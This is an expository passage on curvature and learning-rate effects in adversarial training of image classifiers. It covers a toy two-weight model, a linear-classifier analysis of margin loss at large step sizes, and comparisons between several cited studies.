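Adversarial training can reach low curvature even without sampling noise. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) trained four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, using full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate η. With natural training, the curvature usually rose to about 2/η and stayed there. With adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted down, often far below 2/η. Random changes to the images did not have this effect, so the constantly changing training data cannot explain the decline.

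A model with two weights, a and b, suggests why. If its loss is ½(ab)², every point with a = 0 is a minimum with curvature b². Natural training can stop at a minimum where b² is close to the stability limit, 2/η. If an attacker can shift a by up to ε in either direction, the worst loss is ½(|a| + ε)²b². This is zero only at b = 0, where the curvature is (|a| + ε)². Feng and Paudice prove, for a slightly different loss, that training ends with curvature of order η + ε². At η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.02, up to a constant factor, compared with a stability limit of 200.

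This seems to conflict with Xu and Zhang's observation that curvature grew, but that growth began after they cut the learning rate, which Feng and Paudice never did. The two studies also used different losses. If the learning rate explains the difference, a large batch does not necessarily lead to a sharp minimum while the rate stays high.

But a high learning rate η has its own drawback under attack. In a linear classifier with an L-infinity attack, the weight of a pixel that is always zero only helps the attacker, so training pushes it towards zero. Each update moves the weight by ηεp, where p is the probability given to the wrong class. The weight overshoots zero and keeps switching sign, with an average size of about ηεp/2. With n such weights, the margin under attack falls by about nηε²p/2. For n = 3,000, ε = 8/255 and p = 0.5, the margin falls by 0.07 at η = 0.1 and by 2.4 at η = 3.2,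 the rate that Goyal and colleagues used for natural training at B = 8,192.

Feng and Paudice use this effect to prove that, for any number of updates, there is a data set on which the adversarial loss stays above a fixed level at every constant learning rate. The loss does eventually fall on any data set that a linear classifier can separate under attack. They do not discuss batch size, but scaling the learning rate linearly with B would make the effect grow with B. In their search, Bartoldson and colleagues settled on much lower rates than the linear rule prescribes. They used 0.1 or 0.2 at B = 2,048, where scaling up from η = 0.1 at B = 128 gives 1.6. However, longer training on more data may also favour a lower rate.
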